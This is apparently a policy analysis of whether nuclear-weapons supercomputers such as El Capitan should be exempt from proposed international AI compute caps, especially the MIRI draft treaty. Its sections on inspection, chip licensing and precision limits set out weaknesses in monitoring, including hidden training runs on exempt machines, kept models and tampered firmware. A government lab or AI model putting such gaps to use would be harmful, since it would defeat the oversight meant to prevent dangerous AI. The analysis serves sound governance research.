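The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has presented El Capitan as a contribution to arms control. Its *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan* (2024) calls the computer a "critical component" of keeping a credible deterrent "while upholding international arms control agreements". Corey Hinderstein, then the agency's acting deputy head, told the November briefing that El Capitan would help keep the stockpile reliable "without the need to resume underground nuclear testing".

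A defender can therefore argue that a cap on AI might end up damaging the test ban. American law already provides a route by which this could happen. Each official who assesses the stockpile must report whether any underground test is necessary to resolve a problem, according to the statute as CounselStack publishes it. If so, the official must identify the test and explain why nothing else would resolve the problem. The report must also list tests that would be useful but not necessary, and state whether the country is ready to carry them out. An earlier version of the statute, in Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012), also requires the laboratory heads to say whether their science-based tools are adequate.

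Suppose a treaty prevented Livermore from replacing El Capitan when it wore out. The lab's director would have to report each year whether the remaining tools were good enough. If they weren't, and a warhead had developed a fault, the director would also have to state in that report whether a test was needed. A serious enough fault could then trigger Clinton's safeguard on withdrawing from the test ban.

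If the United States resumed explosive nuclear testing, other countries would probably follow. The Kremlin has warned that Russia would (Madhani, 2025, *Trump's nuclear weapons tests will involve 'noncritical explosions,' not atomic blasts*). Only North Korea has openly exploded a nuclear device this century. An agreement meant to reduce the danger from AI could therefore help end a restraint that has otherwise lasted almost three decades.

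The argument is weakest in assuming that technical doubts decide whether a country tests, because political interest in testing has persisted despite good computers. Four days after Trump's order of October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests would be "noncritical explosions" of a weapon's other parts, with no nuclear explosion. But at the May 2026 hearing, Wright allowed for "other reasons" to test. Williams called testing a "multi-dimensional problem" at the same hearing, according to TASS, and said that adversaries "have no question about how well our weapons work".

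Stewardship computers help people who oppose a return to explosive nuclear testing. In 2025, Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada asked Williams, the nominee to head the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), what he would advise if the president wanted to resume explosive tests. He replied that he "would not advise testing" and that the country should rely on the scientific information, by which he meant non-nuclear experiments and supercomputer modelling, according to a press account reproduced in the Office of Senator Rosen's *Rosen secures commitment from National Nuclear Security Administration nominee* (2025). An NNSA head with poor computers would find that advice harder to give, so good computers have some benefit here, though a modest one compared with saving the test ban.

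Both arguments work only against a cluster cap or a bandwidth limit. A monitoring threshold such as the one in the MIRI draft would leave Livermore all its computing, so anyone who wants to exempt the lab from monitoring has to argue from the need for secrecy.

### What an inspector might learn

El Capitan does its weapons work on classified data, and much of what it calculates is Restricted Data, the American legal category for information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026) describes the laboratories' classified computers as air-gapped, meaning that they have no connection to outside networks. The MIRI draft would have American and Chinese inspectors monitor large clusters. Livermore would probably be extremely reluctant to let an official from a rival nuclear power find out what El Capitan is doing.

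To confirm that a cluster is not training AI, an inspector has to learn something about what it runs. Reading the programs would be the surest method but also the most damaging, because weapons codes contain models and constants that the laboratories checked against more than a thousand American nuclear tests. A rival that obtained them would gain some of the benefit of those tests without conducting any.

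Less intrusive checks, such as monitoring power use and network traffic, might also show when a laboratory started an unusually long series of calculations. If that happened soon after technicians took apart an old warhead, a foreign government might suspect a fault in that type of warhead. A monitoring device attached to an air-gapped machine could also be used to carry data out or bring malicious software in.

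Using international inspectors would also raise a legal problem. Under Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), nuclear-armed parties promise not to help countries without nuclear weapons to make them. Inspectors from those countries would therefore need a way to verify the computers without seeing weapon design information. Inspectors already work in sensitive nuclear sites under agreed limits on what they may see, and a similar arrangement might be possible for computers.

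Secrecy supports exempting El Capitan from inspections of its work, which could expose secrets, but it does not justify leaving the machine out of a register of large clusters. The government already publishes a good deal about El Capitan, including its location, speed and chip type, and the laboratory could hardly object to a treaty declaration that repeated those facts.

### Physics machines that now run AI

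Defenders of an exemption could once have simply argued that AI caps were aimed at other machines. The laboratories bought El Capitan mainly for physics, and it is much smaller than the largest AI sites. On this view, an exemption would apply to a few physics machines well behind the AI frontier, and the cap would still fully cover the sites that worry the treaty's drafters.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) planned to run El Capitan's simulations together with large machine-learning tools built at the laboratory for stewardship and other security work. Machine learning of this sort can be narrow, such as a small model trained to approximate one slow part of a physics calculation. A treaty could fairly easily treat such narrow tools as part of the simulation.

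The Genesis Mission is much broader. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to link the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories with universities and companies through a shared platform of supercomputers, cloud services and scientific data. The order calls for training "scientific foundation models", which are large AI models built on scientific data and adaptable to many tasks, and for AI agents that can carry out research. Williams described his job as running "the dark side of that", according to FedScoop. In September 2026 he wrote that Genesis would help improve warhead designs, discover new materials and speed up production.

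Mission and Vision, the next two supercomputers planned for Los Alamos, reflect the change. The Department of Energy first announced the project in October 2025, and the NNSA gave details in July 2026. HPE will build both machines on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, which will support conventional scientific computing and "agentic" AI, meaning AI that carries out multi-step tasks, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026). Mission is due to be fully deployed in 2027 and Vision in 2028 (Bennet, *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, 2026).

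A test vehicle called Aires Tide is an example of how the laboratories combine the two kinds of work. It is an 11-foot-long metal cone, not a weapon, and it records the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. The NNSA calls it the first tangible demonstration of Genesis.

Engineers gave the requirements for the vehicle and its payload to a commercial frontier AI model, which generated thousands of possible designs. The model had safeguards configured for national security use, and an industry team had spent most of a year at Los Alamos installing it on Venado, a computer built with AI in mind. Simulations on El Capitan then narrowed the options. The engineers and the model refined the remaining designs over several rounds, and people made the final choice. A factory in Albuquerque 3D-printed the body from a nickel alloy, and in May 2026 the laboratories dropped the vehicle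 from 32,000 feet over Utah in two successful flight tests.

The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Announces Aires Tide, a National Security Innovation* (2026) reports that development was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing. Three months later, Williams suggested that each flight test could be perhaps ten times cheaper than one with an ordinary vehicle, which costs $1 million to $2 million. These estimates come from the agency promoting the method, and some of the saving is due to 3D printing.

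Aires Tide does not show that AI can design a nuclear warhead. It has no plutonium and no fusion stage, and a cheap flight test would reveal a mistake in its shape. Williams was stating an intention when he wrote about warheads, but he is serious about it. He wants weapons beyond those the government has already planned, and he told Congress that the NNSA aims to demonstrate novel systems within two years and deliver them to the military within another two. He supports using AI to design and build warheads but says decisions to use nuclear weapons belong to the president alone.

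An exemption that covered only physics simulation would leave out much of what the laboratories now plan to do. It would also have to let them run commercial frontier models on classified machines, where only the American government could see the output. If Genesis trains its own large models on classified weapons data, the exemption would have to cover training too, and the laboratories would then be asking to do some of the work that the caps are meant to control.

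Defenders of an exemption could argue for a narrower one, based on the difference between training a model and running one. According to Williams, Aires Tide used a model that a company had already trained. A treaty might let the laboratories simulate warheads and run approved models without inspection, but hold them to the same limits on training as everyone else. Or it might exempt El Capitan, which ran the simulations, and keep Venado, which ran the model, under the ordinary rules.

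That second division will be harder to make on a platform built for both kinds of work. The first depends on a promise not to train, which other parties could not check if secrecy kept them out. A treaty also could not simply list the laboratories' own machines. Jamison (2026) reports in *NNSA’s Brandon Williams Urges Faster AI Procurement Under Genesis Mission* that the NNSA's classified cloud will host its early Genesis work, so the exemption might have to cover computers that the laboratories use through a private company.

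The argument about certification also changes if the laboratories come to depend on AI for design and assessment, because a cap would interfere with weapons work more directly than it would have in 2024. The American government would have a stronger reason to demand an exemption, but Russia and China would have less reason to grant one, since it would protect faster development of new weapons. Williams told Congress in April that his agency would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would concentrate on producing weapons. The part of his statement on computing does not mention avoiding nuclear tests.

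### Legal precedents

An exemption for stewardship computers could draw on several precedents. The nuclear test ban does not restrict computer simulation. Two recent AI agreements go further and exclude whole areas of government work from their rules. An older clause in nuclear safeguards agreements is closer to what a cluster cap would need, because it deals with equipment and material that inspectors would otherwise monitor.

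The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 2 excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company. Under the Act's preamble, if someone uses an excluded system for another purpose, even temporarily, the rules apply to that use. The rules also cover a system that a company sells for both military and civilian purposes, although a security agency may still use it for its own work without following them.

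European Digital Rights (a network of civil liberties groups) and other organisations objected that governments could use the exclusion to escape the Act's limits on surveillance. The Act has no procedure for an outside body to approve national security claims in advance. The EU's Court of Justice did limit such claims in 2020, when it ruled in a case about communications data that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. However, people can challenge a system in court only if they know it exists.

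The word "exclusively" would fit a stewardship computer badly. El Capitan's builder expects some of the machine's findings to help unclassified research, and Aires Tide used a commercial model that has civilian versions. A strict reading might disqualify a laboratory's machine for sharing its results with drug researchers, while a loose one would let a government keep almost any large cluster outside the cap by giving it some security work.

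The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to other activities that protect national security, provided that they respect international law, including human rights law, and their own democratic institutions. Each party decides which activities qualify. Campaigners and academics had asked the negotiators not to give national security a blanket exemption, because the most intrusive uses of AI are often classed as national security.

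The United States and Britain, both nuclear-armed, signed the convention on the first day. Their signatures show that such states will join an AI treaty that leaves their military work alone, but a treaty that limited that work would be harder for them to accept. The convention and the AI Act are also poor guides to whether a cluster cap can include exemptions, because they mostly protect people from harmful uses of AI. Those rules can still protect a job applicant when a government exempts its own army, whereas a single exempt site could cause a cap on dangerous training runs to fail.

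The safeguards clause has stricter terms. Countries that join the NPT without nuclear weapons accept inspection of their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty bars them from making bombs but not from building nuclear-powered submarines. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model agreement, from the early 1970s, therefore lets a country remove material from inspection for a military use that the treaty allows, which in practice means naval propulsion.

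The country must first tell the agency what it is doing and promise not to use the material in nuclear weapons while it is outside inspection. The two sides then agree on the period or circumstances in which the material will be exempt. The agency keeps a record of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and inspection resumes when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency may not demand classified information about the military activity, and agreeing to the arrangement does not mean that it approves of the activity.

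Critics have long warned that a country could say it was fuelling a submarine, take highly enriched uranium out of inspection and make a bomb. The clause that lets countries withdraw submarine fuel from inspection went unused for decades. Canada might have been the first to invoke it, but dropped its plan for nuclear submarines in 1989. In 2021 Australia announced that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines under the AUKUS partnership, with help from the United States and Britain, whose own submarines run on weapons-grade uranium.

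Australia promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and said it would receive the reactors as sealed units. China objected that the clause was never meant for a transfer of weapons-grade material from nuclear-armed states and called for all IAEA members to discuss it. Arms-control specialists worried more about which countries might use the clause next. Brazil has been developing its own nuclear submarine for decades, and Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned to build naval reactors. A less trusted country could ask for the same terms Australia gets.

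A similar clause for computers could require a government to declare the number and type of exempt chips, promise to run no prohibited training on them, and return them to monitoring when the weapons work ended. The laboratories would keep their secrets, and other parties would at least know how much computing was outside inspection. The arrangement would be weaker for chips than for uranium. Inspectors have a chance of noticing if a country returns less uranium than it took out, but a laboratory could return every chip and still keep a prohibited model it had trained during the exempt period.

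## The case for bringing stewardship computers under a cap

Advocates of a cap worry about what a stewardship computer could be used for if its owner's plans changed, and about how little other governments would know if that happened. This worry doesn't require believing that anyone at Livermore wants to build a dangerous AI. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out this reasoning most fully, though its commentary discusses military data centres in general, not nuclear laboratories specifically.

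### Why one exception matters

Nuclear arms control has survived several failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. The treaty still generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. Scher and colleagues think a treaty on artificial superintelligence could not tolerate such failures. They define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they compare creating just one to a mass thermonuclear exchange. They therefore say that a breakout, in which one party rushes to build a prohibited system before the others can respond, must not succeed "even once". In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher similarly argued for a global treaty on the grounds that a superintelligence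 built anywhere would threaten people everywhere.

The drafters think that even if a government's weapons scientists are more careful than a start-up, care is not enough, because nobody, including regulators and international bodies, yet knows how to make such a system safe. A laboratory might also build one by accident, since no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Good intentions would be no defence under Article II of the draft, which presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. Another draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has a related condition in its preamble. Nobody should create human-level AI until the international community is confident of controlling it, so one government's confidence in its own laboratory would not be enough.

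A machine's purpose can also change. Livermore bought El Capitan mainly for physics, and by 2026 the lab was using the machine's simulations to sort through designs from a commercial AI model. A crisis could bring a faster change, because a government that suspected a rival of breaking out of the cap would have a reason to start its own training run, and an exempt machine would be the obvious place for it.

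An exemption could also endanger the laboratory. Article XII would let parties sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware, as a last resort, if they had credible evidence of a prohibited project. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that declared sites are easier to watch and strike. A rival that couldn't monitor an exempt machine might mistake a burst of activity there for a prohibited project, and an attack on a nuclear weapons laboratory could start a nuclear war. If the laboratory had no such project, inspectors could make that mistake less likely by confirming that the machine was still doing physics.

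This argument won't persuade someone who thinks people could contain a dangerous system after building it. It also assumes that a stewardship computer is powerful enough to train such a system, and part of that assumption can be checked with arithmetic.

### What El Capitan could train

If each of El Capitan's 44,544 chips matches an H100, the machine's peak is about 4.4 × 10^19 16-bit operations a second. Training never runs at the peak, because chips sometimes wait for data and for each other. If Livermore used the whole machine for AI training at 40 percent utilisation, which assumes well-tuned software, it would do about 1.76 × 10^19 operations a second.

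The table compares it with a commercial site of 1.06 million H100-equivalents, the average size of the two largest AI sites, running at the same utilisation.

| Total FLOP | Place in the MIRI draft | El Capitan | Commercial site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Reporting begins | 9 minutes | 24 seconds |
| 10^23 | Limit on further training of existing models | 1.6 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 | Limit on any training run | 16 hours | 40 minutes |
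| 10^25 | 10 times the limit | 6.6 days | 6.6 hours |
| 10^26 | 100 times the limit | 66 days | 2.8 days |
| 10^27 | 1,000 times the limit | 22 months | 28 days |

Even at 10 percent utilisation, El Capitan could exceed the draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in under three days. With the 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume in their estimates, it would take a little over six hours. Training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which El Capitan could match in a little over three days.

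A run of 10^26 FLOP is much less certain. The laboratory would have to give up 66 days of weapons work, or nearly nine months at 10 percent utilisation, and keep the run going through hardware failures. It would also need some of the few people who know how to train a leading model. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, then head of an AI laboratory at Amazon, who said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to do this with a very large computing budget.

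A weapons laboratory could also further train a commercial model that a company had already installed on a classified machine, rather than train a new one. El Capitan would reach the draft's limit for such training in about an hour and a half. This seems a more likely way for a laboratory to break the treaty, because the company has already done the part that takes the most computing.

The case for including El Capitan depends heavily on how much training makes a system dangerous, which nobody knows. The drafters chose 10^24 FLOP as a cautious guess, below the scale at which they expect danger from current methods. If the danger began at 10^27 FLOP, El Capitan would need to run for 22 months without a break to reach it, and exempting the machine would look fairly safe.

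An exemption for stewardship computers would look less safe each year. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls about threefold a year. After three years at that rate, a developer could match what a 10^27 run achieves today with a twenty-seventh of the computing, which El Capitan could supply in 24 days. The draft would ban most of the research behind these gains, but the drafters accept that some progress might continue. An exemption that was harmless when negotiators agreed to it could therefore become dangerous while the same machine is still in use.

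### The largest machines left

While there is no cap, El Capitan adds little to the danger from AI, because anyone with the money to train a leading model can do it faster at a commercial site with 24 times the capacity.

A cap would make the exempt machines much more important. If a treaty limited the size of clusters, companies would have to break theirs up, and the exempt government computers would be the largest left. The MIRI draft would instead let companies keep their large sites under the watch of inspectors. An exempt El Capitan would be nearly 2,800 times the size of the largest cluster anyone else could run without monitoring, so a government that wanted to cheat would use the exempt machine.

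Exempt capacity could also grow. Los Alamos already has two more large machines on the way, and a government could buy further chips for its weapons laboratories or move other AI work into them. An exemption without a ceiling would give it a reason to do so. Negotiators could set a ceiling, but then someone would have to count the chips, and at least part of the treaty would apply to the laboratories after all.

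### Other proposals and military machines

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would let governments halt large training runs. They do not distinguish between military and civilian owners when they describe hardware caps and licences, and their tracking system would register all high-performance AI chips when they are made.

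Regulatory proposals often use two thresholds, 10^20 operations a second for a cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a training run, and crossing either would bring closer scrutiny. El Capitan's 16-bit peak is less than half the cluster threshold, so its size would not trigger that scrutiny, yet it could reach the training threshold in under a week. To catch such a run, negotiators would need a lower threshold for clusters or a way to count operations inside the chips.

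Offline licensing, one of the controls Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, would count each chip's operations against a budget. When a chip has used up its budget, it stops or slows severely until an outside authority issues a new licence. They point out that this can work on air-gapped machines, since someone can carry the licence in on physical media. Livermore could therefore accept a limit without connecting El Capitan to an outside network or showing anyone its codes.

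It is unclear whether a computing budget could leave room for physics and still prevent training. At its Linpack speed, El Capitan would do about 5.7 × 10^25 operations in a year. That is 57 times the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, so a budget that large would not prevent a prohibited run. At its speed on the conjugate gradient test, it would do about 5.5 × 10^23 operations in a year, roughly half the limit, and a budget that small would rule out a prohibited run. Real weapons codes probably run at speeds between these two, and licensing would be much more useful if they run close to the lower one.

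Tampering is another difficulty. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that licences built into firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, could be ready within a year. They rate this version's resistance to tampering as low, especially against a well-resourced opponent, which a state weapons laboratory would be.

*A Narrow Path*, a broader plan from the campaign group ControlAI, asks countries to immediately adopt measures that should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep those controls from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry or rogue development, including by states. Since the plan is meant to guard against rogue development by states, it would be inconsistent to treat government ownership as proof that a computer is safe.

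But ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence rather than the machines themselves. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new American data centres because people could still build dangerous systems abroad or in existing ones. They add that restricting AI in the United States alone would weaken the country militarily. A prohibition on superintelligence would let El Capitan continue its physics work, but other governments would still want to check that it did nothing else.

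Anthony Aguirre's Keep the Future Human proposes global limits on the computing used to run AI models as well as to train them. A weapons laboratory that promised to run approved models and train none could still exceed such a limit. Scher and colleagues are less concerned about running models, because the ones available in August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warn that such use gets harder to monitor as models improve.

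*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares several international proposals, including Belfield's for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. A close copy of the NPT might favour the owners of stewardship computers, since that treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The paper finds that all the proposals depend on technology that is not yet good enough, such as meters on chips and ways to verify what a chip is doing without exposing private data. Weapons laboratories would have more use than most for such verification.

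### What the draft would require of a weapons laboratory

Countries could start implementing the MIRI draft without this technology, because much of it relies on people, cameras and records. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would send a register of its covered clusters to the Coalition Technical Body, which would run inspections. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The country would update it at least every 90 days. Most of this information is already public for El Capitan. Other countries may have unannounced weapons computers, but Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programmes bought their chips through suppliers whose records investigators could trace.

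The owner would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, wait for approval and let inspectors watch. Broken chips would count as working ones until they had been destroyed under supervision and the technical body had certified their destruction. Otherwise a country could report good chips as scrap and use them somewhere else. These procedures would be a regular chore for a laboratory with tens of thousands of chips. The laboratory would probably also prefer not to have foreigners in the room when it destroyed hardware that had held classified data.

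Article VII adds continuous checks on what the chips are doing. The technical body could use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, devices on the chips, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It could also require the owner to declare each job, and could then rerun some jobs to check the declarations. Rerunning would be especially hard for Livermore to accept, because whoever did it would need the weapons code. If the technical body could not confirm that a machine was doing no prohibited work, the owner would have to switch it off.

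The duties are heaviest when a laboratory trains a model. The advance report Article IV requires must include all the training code and data. Staff from the technical body would examine the data under supervision, on site if necessary, and a log would record their access. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices, but the technical body could ask for copies of the model during and after training. The commentary lists classified data among the secrets these rules are meant to protect.

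The draft is inconsistent about whether the run needs approval. Article IV requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before the run begins, so an American weapons laboratory would need China's permission. The commentary describes only a duty to report, so the laboratory would just have to inform China.

These rules could expose weapons secrets even when the AI is harmless. If Livermore trained a model to imitate part of a weapons code, the training data would include that code's output. A small model might stay under 10^22 FLOP and need no report, but a training run using all of El Capitan would pass that threshold in nine minutes. The draft offers a way around this problem by letting the technical body create "carveouts", such as a presumption of approval, for training that its director considers safe. The United States or China could veto them. Narrow physics models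 would be good candidates for a carveout.

Other articles would affect the laboratories' future machines. The draft permits enough chip production to replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses, which partly addresses the worry that Livermore could not replace El Capitan when it wore out. But it restricts research into faster AI chips and better ways of making them. The technical body would decide which research to monitor and which to ban. Under a strict ban, Livermore could replace El Capitan but might not get a much faster machine.

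### Lighter inspection under Article VII(5)

To accommodate secrecy, paragraph 5 of Article VII lets the technical body use different methods at different clusters, depending on how likely each one is to run AI and how sensitive it is for national security. At a sensitive site, foreign inspectors might have less physical access, follow stricter security rules, and rely more on automated equipment.

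Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their commentary that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want their data centres monitored, some of which would exceed the threshold even though they have nothing to do with AI. Paragraph 5 is meant to make the treaty easier for these organisations to accept, but it does not exempt them. The drafters still see a need to verify that these sites are not doing dangerous AI work.

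Another part of Article VII suggests a method that might suit El Capitan, in which the technical body restricts the numerical precision of a machine's chips to separate AI from other work. If El Capitan could use only 64-bit arithmetic, it could still run traditional physics simulations but would train AI much more slowly. At 40 percent of its double-precision peak, it would take about ten days to reach 10^24 FLOP and almost three years to reach 10^26. Weekly inspections would then have a chance of catching a prohibited run before it finished. The restriction would also slow the laboratory's own machine learning, and it is uncertain whether anyone could lock a chip's precision against the wishes of a government that has physical possession of it.

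A machine that did only physics would be an easy case under paragraph 5, because it would be both highly sensitive and unlikely to train AI. Venado, Mission and Vision are harder cases. Their sensitivity as machines at a weapons laboratory is a reason for lighter checks, but Los Alamos wants them partly for AI, which is a reason for stricter ones. The draft leaves the technical body to decide which reason should count for more.

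Scher and colleagues also admit that different rules for different sites could hurt the treaty if people saw them as unfair. A company running an old chatbot might have inspectors and cameras in its data centre, while a weapons laboratory with a machine of the same size had only sensors. Countries without nuclear weapons could reasonably resent a treaty that gave nuclear-armed countries lighter AI inspections.

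The draft's voting rules would also favour the United States and China over other nuclear-armed states. The two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council. Either could veto the technical body's decisions, and both would have to agree to a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. The United States could therefore block a challenge inspection at Livermore or an order to switch El Capitan off, and China could do the same for its own machines. This could give both countries much of the protection of an exemption. Russia, Britain, France and the other nuclear-armed states would not have this protection unless the council admitted them. The technical body would also have to pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments, including what inspectors found out about a Russian or French weapons computer.

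## How much computing a stockpile needs without explosive tests

If Livermore could maintain the existing warheads with a much smaller machine than El Capitan, a limit on cluster size would do little harm to the weapons programme. The laboratories could still object to inspectors on grounds of secrecy, but they would have a weaker case for exemption from the limit. The laboratories say they need more computing than they have, though some veterans of the weapons programme think they need far less.

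The National Academies committee reports that people often ask the laboratories "How much is enough?" and answers that it depends on what the simulation is for. No computer can calculate every relevant process at its true scale, but trying out different models and comparing the results with experiments is already routine. The dispute is about how far beyond this routine work the laboratories have to go, and for which warheads.

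### Where the 100-teraflop target came from

ASCI's planners started with the goal of simulating a complete nuclear explosion in three dimensions, quickly enough for the results to be useful. Siegfried Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, told Congress in March 1996 that three-dimensional calculations would need roughly 1,000 times as much memory and would take about 100 years on the machines of the day.

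Moving from two dimensions to three can multiply the size of a calculation by 1,000. A two-dimensional code assumes that a warhead is the same all the way round its axis, so it only has to calculate a flat slice. A slice 1,000 cells wide and 1,000 cells high has a million cells, and adding a third dimension at the same level of detail makes a billion. A machine 10,000 times faster would finish a 100-year calculation in under four days. The planners wanted a speed increase of about that size, which meant 100 teraflops.

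President Clinton announced the goal at Los Alamos in February 1998 and asked Congress for $517 million towards it, according to Route Fifty's *Energy shoots for 100 teraFLOPS by 2004* (1998). Sandia National Laboratories' *Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASCI) Program Plan* for 2001 to 2005 describes the aim as simulating a full weapon system on a 100-teraflop machine by 2005.

The laboratories were running three-dimensional simulations before they had that machine. *Computer Simulation and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2002) describes the early results. It was written by Peter Zimmerman, a former chief scientist of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and David Dorn, who had designed weapons at Livermore. In 1999 Livermore used all of Blue Pacific for 20 days to simulate the explosion of a primary, the fission stage of a weapon. The simulation used 0.3 terabytes of memory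 and showed why a nuclear test had failed more than 20 years earlier. The next year Los Alamos simulated a secondary, the fusion stage, in about 42 days of running time on two machines.

On these computers, which had 3 or 4 percent of the target speed, the laboratories could already simulate each half of a weapon in three dimensions, though slowly and in less detail than they wanted. The target was a sensible estimate of when such work would become practical, not a minimum below which stewardship would fail.

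### The price of finer detail

Halving the width of the cells takes sixteen times as much computing because the work grows in proportion to n⁴, where n is the number of cells along each side of the mesh. The number of cells grows as n³, and the number of time steps grows as n. The steps have to get shorter as the cells get narrower because the usual methods break down if a shock wave can cross more than one cell in a single step. Ten times the computing therefore reduces the cell width only by a factor of about 1.8, the fourth root of ten.

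In Science & Technology Review (2000), Mark Seager, who led Livermore's work on the ASCI machines, said a computer of about 10 teraflops put the programme halfway to its goal "on a logarithmic scale". By the fourth-root rule, the remaining tenfold increase would make the cells another 1.8 times narrower.

The memory needed grows more slowly, in proportion to n³, but computer makers have also found memory harder to increase. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ASCI Computing Systems Roadmap* planned 60 teraflops and 25 to 35 terabytes of memory for Purple, the machine that eventually met the target. At the same ratio, a 100-teraflop Purple would have had 42 to 58 terabytes, or roughly 50. El Capitan has about 5,700 terabytes, with 128 gigabytes in each of its AMD chips.

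El Capitan's peak speed is about 28,000 times the old target. Speed alone would allow cells 13 times narrower than Purple's in the same running time, but El Capitan has only about 114 times Purple's memory, which limits the cells to just under five times narrower. The laboratory can use the remaining speed for more detailed physics in each cell or for more runs.

By the same arithmetic, a cap would reduce a simulation's resolution by a smaller factor than it reduces computing power. With a tenth of El Capitan's speed and memory, Livermore could run the same kind of simulation with cells a little over twice as wide. Programmers can also use small cells only where fine detail matters, such as at the burning front of the explosive, although simulations on the resulting irregular meshes run poorly on modern machines.

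Scientists can test whether wider cells matter. Schwitters, Abarbanel and colleagues (2003) describe one such test in *Requirements for ASCI*, a report for JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that advises the US government. Weapons scientists ran a calculation of how materials move with seven cell sizes, the largest 64 times the smallest. Below a certain size, the results that mattered stopped changing, so even smaller cells would have been a waste for that calculation.

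But the check varied the cells in only one direction, and cell size is only part of the problem. Livermore estimates that a better treatment of how hot matter absorbs radiation would need 125 times the memory in each cell and 500 times as many operations. Replacing a scripted burn of the chemical explosive with realistic chemistry would take 40 times the memory. Both involve networks of reactions among possibly thousands of species, and scientists have no single number they can keep halving until the answer stops changing.

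Schwitters and colleagues concluded that nobody could name a level of computing and be confident it was "sufficient" for stewardship. The laboratories therefore can't prove that El Capitan is big enough, and they would also struggle to prove that a machine a tenth of the size is too small.

### The case for machines beyond exascale

In 2023, before El Capitan was finished, the National Academies committee found that the laboratories' needs would outgrow it. The committee based much of its argument on problems that even an exascale machine can't solve.

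The chemical explosive in a primary burns in a layer tens of microns thick, about a ten-thousandth of the primary's size. Dividing a cube the size of the primary into cells that small would take about a trillion cells, and the laboratories estimate that a predictive calculation would need billions to trillions. The chemistry typically involves hundreds of species and thousands of possible reactions, many of which last about a trillionth of a second. A pioneering simulation on ASCI Red needed about a billion cells for one cubic millimetre of explosive, even though it left out friction and used a crude model of the burning.

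Simulating neutrons takes a lot of computing for a different reason. At each point in the weapon, the code has to track how many neutrons are travelling in each direction at each energy. Livermore told the committee that its codes need up to 1 kilobyte per cell to follow the motion of materials, but 40 to 240 kilobytes per cell for one common method of following neutrons.

Simulating atmospheric re-entry in full detail is also impractical. Sandia estimates that a 50-exaflop machine would need about three days to simulate one thousandth of a second of the change from smooth to turbulent flow around a vehicle. El Capitan would need eight to twelve weeks. The committee also expects exascale or larger machines to help with the effects of plutonium ageing and with subcritical experiments on scaled-down primaries in Nevada.

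The laboratories gave the committee figures for their actual workload before El Capitan. "Hero" calculations are rare, very large runs that inform important decisions about the stockpile.

| Calculation | Memory (terabytes) | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, two-dimensional | 0.1 to 2 | 1 hour to 1 week |
| Routine, small three-dimensional | 1.3 to 12.8 | 1 day to 2 weeks |
| Larger three-dimensional | 64 to 256 | 10 to 100 hours |
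| Hero | 20 to 600 | 6 days to 6 months |
| Hero, at the detail experts want | 5,000 to 10,000 | Months or years |

The last row is the committee's estimate for an exascale machine. Even in the larger Los Alamos hero runs, scientists used cruder approximations than the experts thought desirable. Only the smallest of the calculations the experts preferred would fit in El Capitan's memory.

The physics in this case is hard to fault, but the case is weaker as evidence that the existing warheads depend on the answers. The committee took its workload figures from the laboratories that want the machines. It also says that confidence in the current weapons was high in all recent assessments, which the laboratories made before El Capitan existed. Since nobody can yet predict from a solid explosive's ingredients how it will detonate, the laboratories rely on models fitted to experiments and on extensive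 tests of each new batch, which they could continue to do under a cap.

In a nontechnical finding, the committee says the world situation strengthens the need for leadership in computing as "an important element of deterrence". If having the biggest machine is itself part of deterrence, no calculation about warheads could show that a smaller one is enough.

### One large machine or many smaller ones

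A cluster cap does not have to limit how many clusters a laboratory owns. Schwitters and colleagues distinguish between capability, the most computing power that can go into a single job, and capacity, the total power of all the machines. A cap would reduce capability, but a laboratory could replace much of the lost capacity by buying more small clusters.

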